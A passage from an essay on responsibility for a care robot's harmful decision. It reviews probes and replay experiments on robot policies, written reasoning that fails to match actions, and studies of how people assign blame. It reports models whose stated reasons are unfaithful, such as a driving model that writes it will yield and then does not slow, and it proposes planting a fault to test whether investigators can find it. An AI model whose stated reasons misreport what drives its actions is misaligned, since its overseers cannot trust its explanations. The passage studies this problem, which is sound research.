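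Probes already work for simpler matters. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate how much of a task remained, using only successful runs of π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. A monitor based on the probe predicts failure if the estimate falls too far behind schedule. On six real tasks, it rated a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one 78 per cent of the time. Such a monitor might not have helped the woman, because it ignores a robot that is ahead of schedule, and a robot whose goal is to finish its round gets ahead by leaving her.

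A probe can also find information that the policy does not use. *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) studied a small policy called Octo, which receives the current camera image and the one before it. Part of the earlier image could be decoded from the network's activity at almost every depth. But the current image contained almost all of that information too, and the policy relied noticeably more on the earlier image only when the current one was completely blacked out. So if a probe showed that the care robot's network had represented the woman as confused, the engineers still could not conclude that this had affected what the robot did. Her family might wrongly take the result to mean that the robot knew she was confused and left anyway.

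### Changing one thing and running the night again

To find out what the robot acted on, the engineers have to change something and see whether it acts differently. Grant and colleagues did this in more than 420,000 runs of six robot policies. They recorded a network's activity during one task and inserted it while the robot was viewing a different scene with a different instruction. One policy, π0.5, followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. Two others did so a little more than half the time.

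They then tried this on a real arm and moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm reached for the old position and closed on the wrong block if one was there, or on nothing. This explains why the soup ended up on the floor. The policy was largely moving towards a fixed point in space, though it had seemed to understand where soup belongs. The researchers found this explanation without understanding every weight.

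Changing the instruction was also informative. When they left it blank, one policy still completed 96 per cent of a set of tasks in which the scene gave the goal away, but only 12 per cent of a set in which it did not. The engineers in the care home could do something similar with a good recording and the right copy of the network. Suppose they replay the woman's refusal 100 times under each of three conditions:

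| Recording | Runs in which the robot leaves |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Her voice removed | 88 |
| Brighter room | 15 |

In this hypothetical result, the light strongly affected the robot's behaviour and her refusal had almost no effect, so a post-hoc rule that mentioned her firm voice would have been misleading.

The engineers would still not know why the light mattered. The dim light might have hidden the confusion on her face. Or most of the dim rooms in the training recordings might have contained sleeping residents, whom good carers leave alone. The engineers could find out which by removing those recordings, retraining the robot and replaying the night again, but only the manufacturer has the data.

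Replay has other limits. If dim light and a firm voice were each enough to make the robot leave, changing them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered, so the engineers also have to change them together. A brightened image may be unlike those the network was trained on, and that alone may cause odd behaviour. Once the robot moves differently than it did in the recording, the recording no longer shows what its cameras would have captured or how the woman might have reacted, so the engineers have to rely on a simulation of her.

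### Reasons that a robot writes down

Some newer robots write out their reasoning in words before they act. This text may have little to do with the action, so investigators can't rely on it alone to explain what the robot did. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its movements a "faithfulness gap".

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested this on DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm and writes a new passage of text before each short series of movements. They replaced the text and tested each version on the same 100 tasks.

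| Text given to the robot | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Reasoning with the chosen action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. When the robot wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way 9 per cent of the time and the opposite way 14.9 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases it hardly moved. Some of those may not be errors, since a closed gripper doesn't need to close again, but the movements in the wrong direction are hard to explain that way.

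By contrast, the written reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, does influence what it does. In one scene, the model was about to drive through a turn because it was responding to a green light for traffic going straight on. It slowed down when Karnik and colleagues replaced its reasoning with text about the yellow arrow that applied to its own lane. Across 300 difficult simulated drives, correcting the model's reasoning as it wrote reduced the collision rate from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent.

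Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a model's performance from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. They added hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to pictures of 66 road scenes. The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 both mentioned the hazard and drove accordingly in only 4.6 per cent of cases. In one scene, it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. The hazards came from an image generator and were unlike anything in the model's training, so the figure is weak evidence of how it ordinarily drives.

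Foutter and colleagues also trained a driving model to keep its observations, reasons and actions consistent. On ordinary scenes in Germany, it passed all five of their consistency checks 61.4 per cent of the time, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model trained only to drive accurately. On the scenes with added hazards, it passed only 7.6 per cent of the time, though this was still the highest rate. They point out that a model could pass every check and still choose its actions in some other way, which would make its stated reasons a rationalisation.

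If the care robot had written "she is lucid and wants to go alone", an investigator should treat the sentence as a hypothesis about why the robot left. She could test it by replacing the sentence with "she is confused and might fall" and replaying the night. If the robot still left, the sentence was not the reason. If it stayed, the sentence mattered, but the investigator would still have to find out why the network had written it. In a robot built to choose its actions from stored reasons, the recorded reason is the one it acted on, though the robot may still misperceive the resident.

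### Cause, explanation and justification

These methods mostly find causes, but people often want an explanation or a justification. A cause of the robot's departure is something that, had it been different, would have kept the robot there. An explanation picks out the causes that matter to the person asking and connects them in a way that person can follow. A justification is a reason why leaving was right, or at least acceptable.

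The dim light could be a cause of the robot's leaving. If the network had learned from recordings of sleeping residents to leave dim rooms, that would be an explanation, and a rather damning one. If the woman had been lucid and wanted privacy, that would have been a justification, even if the network had responded only to the light. The robot would then have done the right thing for no good reason, and Aristotle would not have called that virtuous.

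Coeckelbergh warns against assuming that the AI must be the cause. He says that "many things" can contribute, as well as many people, including sensors and software that go wrong only in combination. He cites a suggestion that a faulty sensor contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610. The care robot had no broken part, but its microphone might have cut out the hesitation that a carer would have heard in the woman's voice.

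| Who is asking | What they need to know about the robot | What they need to know about people |
|---|---|---|
| A court | Whether a defect caused the fall | Whether their conduct was reasonable, if the claim depends on fault |
| A safety investigator | Which causes someone can change in other robots too | What they knew and did, without a finding of blame |
| The family | An explanation they can follow | Why they thought it acceptable to leave her with the robot |

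None of the three strictly needs a justification from the robot itself. A court can compare the robot's behaviour with that of a good carer, and an investigator can recommend brighter lights. The family can reasonably demand a justification from the manager and the designers, and calling the network a black box does not provide one. Even without understanding the network, the manager and designers can explain what they tested, what they decided not to test, and what the alternative to the robot was.

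The family would still want to know whether the robot had misjudged a difficult case or had learned to hurry. Engineers can sometimes tell which by replaying the situation with changes. For example, if the robot stays whenever they remove the next resident from its schedule, it had probably learned to hurry.

### Findings that would favour each view

Matthias's view would gain support if manufacturers tested every situation that experienced carers could suggest and serious failures still occurred at random in other situations. If most failures instead occurred in situations someone had named beforehand, such as caring for confused residents at night, the people who hadn't tested those situations would look responsible. The recent tests suggest the second outcome, because the failures had patterns and a few hundred trials were enough to find them. But researchers choose tests in which they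 expect failures, so the results don't show how often robots fail in ordinary use.

The case for letting robots act only on reasons they can state would be stronger if investigators kept failing to explain learned policies and if robots with readable rules cared for people nearly as well as robots with learned policies. It would be weaker if replay and probes became reliable enough to recover the reasons for a robot's actions after an accident. For the robot itself to seem responsible, its stated reasons would at least have to drive its actions across many situations, which DeepThinkVLA's text does not do. The robot would also have to revise those reasons when someone showed it that they were bad.

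Compensation without proof of blame would be especially attractive if competent experts examined the same network and disagreed about what had gone wrong, because victims who had to prove blame would be paying for an argument that nobody could win. If independent teams agreed, the case for compulsory records would be stronger, because the teams would have needed those records to reach agreement.

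Researchers could test this last point by training a care robot with a deliberate fault, such as a small reward for leaving dim rooms. They could then stage a fall and give the recordings and the network to several teams who do not know about the reward. If most teams found the fault, a manufacturer could no longer tell a family that nobody can know why the robot left.

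## Whom people blame when a robot acts wrongly

Even if the engineers discovered why the robot left, the family, the newspapers and perhaps a jury would decide for themselves whom to blame. Several of the competing views rest on guesses about what they would decide. Danaher expects people to want a culprit even when nobody deserves punishment. Sparrow thinks people would be reluctant to hold a machine morally responsible. Sharkey worries that calling robots ethical makes people overlook the humans behind them. Psychologists have tested versions of these guesses, mostly by giving people a short story and asking them to rate everyone in it.

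### A robot that withheld twenty dollars

*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) studied blame by staging a dispute between people and a robot. Each of 40 undergraduates spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot, which then scored their scavenger hunt wrongly and denied them a $20 prize. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent said the robot was at least partly to blame. Participants held it less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

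However, Time pointed out that people in another room were controlling Robovie, the robot the students blamed. A robot that talks and seems to make up its own mind can evidently attract blame without deciding anything.

How autonomous a robot appears may greatly affect how much people blame it. *Who is responsible?* (2025) reviews an experiment in which participants blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as the surroundings, but blamed an autonomous one almost as much as a human. It also cites a contrary result, in which people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency.

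### Doing nothing, and knowing better

The care robot's mistake was to step back, and people may judge robots harshly for such inaction. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people about a runaway train in a mine. A repairman or a repair robot could divert it, which would kill one miner and save four. Participants were more likely to expect the robot to divert the train than the man, and they blamed the robot more if it did not.

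*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) similarly reports that participants blamed robots more than humans when both only gave advice. The difference was larger when the advice was to do nothing (average ratings of 5.3 for robots and 3.4 for humans) than when it was to act (4.2 and 3.3), but the evidence that the kind of advice mattered was inconclusive.

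Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, studied what people think a machine knows. They gave each of 513 Americans one of 12 versions of a story in which Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater, and asked them to rate Jarvis from 1 to 7. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season followed and many people fell ill, or heavy rain prevented any harm.

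Participants ascribed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the man and the company. Stuart and Kneer suspected that participants might be speaking loosely, so they also offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information". Participants did not prefer these for the robot. Whether Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on blame. A jury might therefore blame the care robot more if a probe suggested that its network had represented the woman as confused.

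When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the man or the company. Oddly, when the robot knew about the pollution, they blamed it less if people fell ill than if the rain prevented harm. That last difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

Stuart and Kneer suspect that once someone is hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible. Those who think makers and users remain responsible would welcome this. But a robot trained on people's blame could come to prefer risky actions, because people would complain less when someone falls than when someone nearly falls.

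### Sparrow's pilot in three countries

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reports an experiment based on Sparrow's example, with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the scenario, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and others that it was an AI system called EMEX2. Both groups rated how far the pilot and the general had caused the deaths, and then how far each was morally responsible, from 1 to 7.

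Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but on average they still rated its responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. The exception was Japan, where the average was not clearly different from the midpoint. Sparrow therefore seems to be wrong that people would baulk at holding a machine responsible, but this does not affect his argument that they should baulk at it.

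In all three countries, participants held the general more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent Woods, the human pilot. When Kneer and Christen averaged the responsibility ratings for the pilot and the general, replacing Woods with the AI made no significant difference. This fits Danaher's prediction, because people want someone to answer for the deaths just as much when the pilot is a machine.

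Königs and other critics of the gap view can welcome the same result, since most people apparently agree with them that a human is responsible. Matthias could reply that people are blaming a man who lacked control. The ratings cannot settle this dispute, because they measure how much people blame the general, and the two sides disagree about whether he deserves it.

Kneer and Christen also found that the general who sent the AI received more blame than one who sent a human, but less than the human pilot did. They connect this with an experiment by Feier and colleagues, in which superiors escaped punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. If people judge the care home case the same way, they will blame the manager more for the robot's mistake than for a carer's, but less than they would have blamed the carer.

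### Punishment that few expect to work

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about harm in medicine or war, and repeated the study with a representative sample of 244. An AI program, a robot or a human caused the harm, either under supervision or fully autonomously. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 3.

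| | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of what it or they did | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted to punish machines to some extent, but on average they doubted that punishment would deter the machine or serve as retribution. They did think that machines could learn from their wrongs. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay damages.

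Participants who believed that machines could reform were no keener to punish them than anyone else, but those who thought punishment would deter machines or serve as retribution were keener. This makes it less likely that participants partly meant retraining by "punishment", a reading that would make their answers less contradictory. Their wish to punish looks more like the desire for retribution that Danaher describes, and many had it without believing that it could be satisfied. Others wanted no punishment for machines at all.

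People can also separate punishment from blame. *People may punish, but not blame robots* (Ruijten, Frank and colleagues, 2021) examines reactions to a robot that admits its wrongdoing. The low ratings for awareness also fit evidence from Noh, cited by Tibebu and Shemtaga, that people readily treat AI as a moral agent while denying that it is conscious.

Lima and colleagues also found that when the machine was fully autonomous, participants held its supervisor less responsible but held the others involved, such as the manufacturer, more responsible. The public seems to think that a machine's autonomy strengthens the case for blaming its maker, contrary to what one might expect from Matthias's argument.

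### Two drivers who miss a pedestrian

People may be more lenient towards makers when a human could have stepped in. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports three American studies that asked 2,538 participants about cars that kill a pedestrian. Some cars had two drivers, one to drive and the other to correct mistakes. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that one, and it hardly mattered whether it was a human or a machine. The table gives results from the second study for cases in which nobody swerved. The ratings run from 0 to 100 and combine judgements of blame and of causing the death.

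| Who drove | Who should have corrected the mistake | Rating of the human | Rating of the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No one | 76 | 36 |
| Human | Machine | 73 | 49 |
| Machine | Human | 70 | 60 |
| Machine | No one | 33 | 76 |

When a human and a machine shared the driving and both failed, participants blamed the machine less than the human, whichever of them was driving. They also blamed it less than a machine that drove alone. Participants did not think the machine was less competent, so perceived competence does not explain the difference.

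The supervisor in the care home could appear in either of the last two rows. People may blame her more than the robot's maker if they see her as its second driver, but most of the blame should fall on the maker if they see her as a passenger because she was two corridors away. A manufacturer therefore has a good reason to describe its robot as "supervised" in its brochures. Who ends up in Elish's moral crumple zone would then depend on the wording as well as on who was nearest.

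Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient towards manufacturers when both the human driver and the automated car had made mistakes, and suggested that national safety rules might be needed instead. They pointed to a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, after which a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of this. The later verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* only partly fits the prediction, because the jury put most of the fault on the driver but was not lenient towards Tesla.

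The tendency to blame the machine less than the human may not apply to the care robot's choice between respecting the woman's wishes and keeping her safe. Participants did not show this tendency in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five.

### Explanations that protect the maker

If the robot could explain itself, its maker might gain more from this than the family. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post-hoc explanations can move blame away from designers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

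1. To blame someone is partly to respond to the reasons on which they acted.
2. A system that explains its decision appears to have acted on reasons.
3. People will therefore tend to see it as acting intentionally, or at least as capable of having done better.
4. They will blame the system more, and its designers' part in the decision will be harder to see.

People could also blame the person affected. An explanation such as "you would have got the loan with more collateral" suggests that the applicant had some control over the decision, although she may have no way of finding the collateral. Designers choose which explanations people receive, so they could deliberately shift blame this way. A care robot that announced "I am leaving because you asked me to" would give the woman's family a reason to blame her.

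Lima and colleagues recommend systems whose workings people can follow from the start, because these draw attention to the choices designers made. They also want designers to test explanations on the people who will receive them. This may not avoid the problem, because a robot with a readable list of reasons, like the one Baum and colleagues designed, might seem even more like an agent than a black box with an explanation added.

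Three of the same researchers soon tested part of the argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023). They gave 1,153 Americans stories about someone called Taylor. In one, an AI system rejects Taylor's job application. In others, a hospital's system gives Taylor low priority despite signs of a heart attack or kidney failure, and in some versions Taylor dies. Depending on the version, the system gives no reason, an ordinary reason such as a lack of experience, or a discriminatory one, such as that Taylor is a woman. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and its user each deserved.

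Across the three studies, an ordinary explanation did not change how much participants blamed anyone. This counts equally against the worry that an explanation alone will shift blame to the machine and the hope that it will direct blame to the responsible humans. A discriminatory explanation did increase blame, mostly for the developer and less so for the user, but it had almost no effect on blame for the machine. When Taylor died, blame increased most for the hospital.

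Blame therefore seems to depend more on what an explanation reveals than on whether there is one. People would probably blame the care robot's maker more if the maker had to admit that the robot had learned to hurry, but they might not if the robot said only that the woman had refused help.

In the third study, some participants also read that the system had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the effect of learned behaviour. The information had no significant effect on blame, but it also barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had, so the result is weak evidence that learning makes no difference. Participants may have assumed that programmers control whatever a program does.

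The best predictor of blame for the machine was whether a participant thought machines can be blamed at all. Participants who emphasised the machine's role blamed the developer slightly more than others did, which is some evidence against Sharkey's worry.

Taylor's story is a poor substitute for a robot that talks to residents every day. Lima and colleagues themselves cite an earlier experiment in which people blamed a machine's users less after the machine explained its mistake. None of these experiments described a machine as virtuous. According to *Who is responsible?*, Tollon's analysis suggests that people should hold an AI more responsible if it seems more like an agent, but this is an argument rather than a measurement. If a manufacturer advertises a robot as kind and patient, people could blame the robot, feel betrayed by the manufacturer, or both.

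### When the machine cannot be liable

People rating blame on a scale from 0 to 6 can blame everyone at once, but a jury may have to divide the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a study in which 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each judged two of four cases about generative AI, including a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that an AI cannot legally be at fault.

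At first, 36 per cent of the participants assigned some fault to the AI. When these participants had to reassign that fault, they often gave some of it to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the company. Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. It occurred in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

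This could cost the woman money. Suppose a juror assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the manufacturer, 20 per cent to the home and 30 per cent to the robot. The juror is then told that the robot cannot be at fault, and moves 10 of its 30 points to the woman because she waved the robot away. In most American states she would lose a tenth of her compensation. In the few states that still bar claims by anyone slightly at fault, she would lose all of it. When Nguyen and colleagues explained such rules to participants, with a calculator that showed the payments, the participants rarely changed how they divided the fault.

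The scapegoat that Danaher feared could therefore be the person who was hurt, and not only someone like the supervisor.

### What a questionnaire leaves out

Real verdicts cannot confirm this, because an AI is never a party to the case. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a jury that blames a robot cannot say so in its verdict. Their participants also each read a paragraph and decided alone, whereas jurors hear witnesses, argue with one another and know that someone will have to pay. They cite Valerie Hans's research on actual jurors, which found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, which would help the woman, but were also suspicious of injured people, which would count against her.

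The stories also include facts that people would dispute in a real case. Stuart and Kneer told participants whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and Awad and colleagues made it clear who had made a mistake. In the care home, nobody can say what the network had registered, and people disagree about whether leaving was a mistake. None of these experiments tested whether an opaque robot might lead people to blame its maker for selling something nobody understands, or to give up and call the fall an accident.

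Victims may behave differently from paid survey participants. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, some people attacked other self-driving cars. No one would have predicted this from the rating of 1.42 for punishment. A victim's family might also want an apology more than a punishment, but no one asked participants about that. Regulators have different aims from both groups, as California's response to the Cruise crash showed.

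Most of the experiments also predate the widespread use of AI. Nguyen and colleagues report that almost half of American adults had used a generative AI chatbot by June 2026, so people's ideas about what machines know and intend may have changed since the experiments.

Studies of blame also cannot show that the blame is deserved, however many people take part. If nine in ten people blamed the supervisor, that would be a good reason to protect her from them, but she still could not have reached the bedroom in time.
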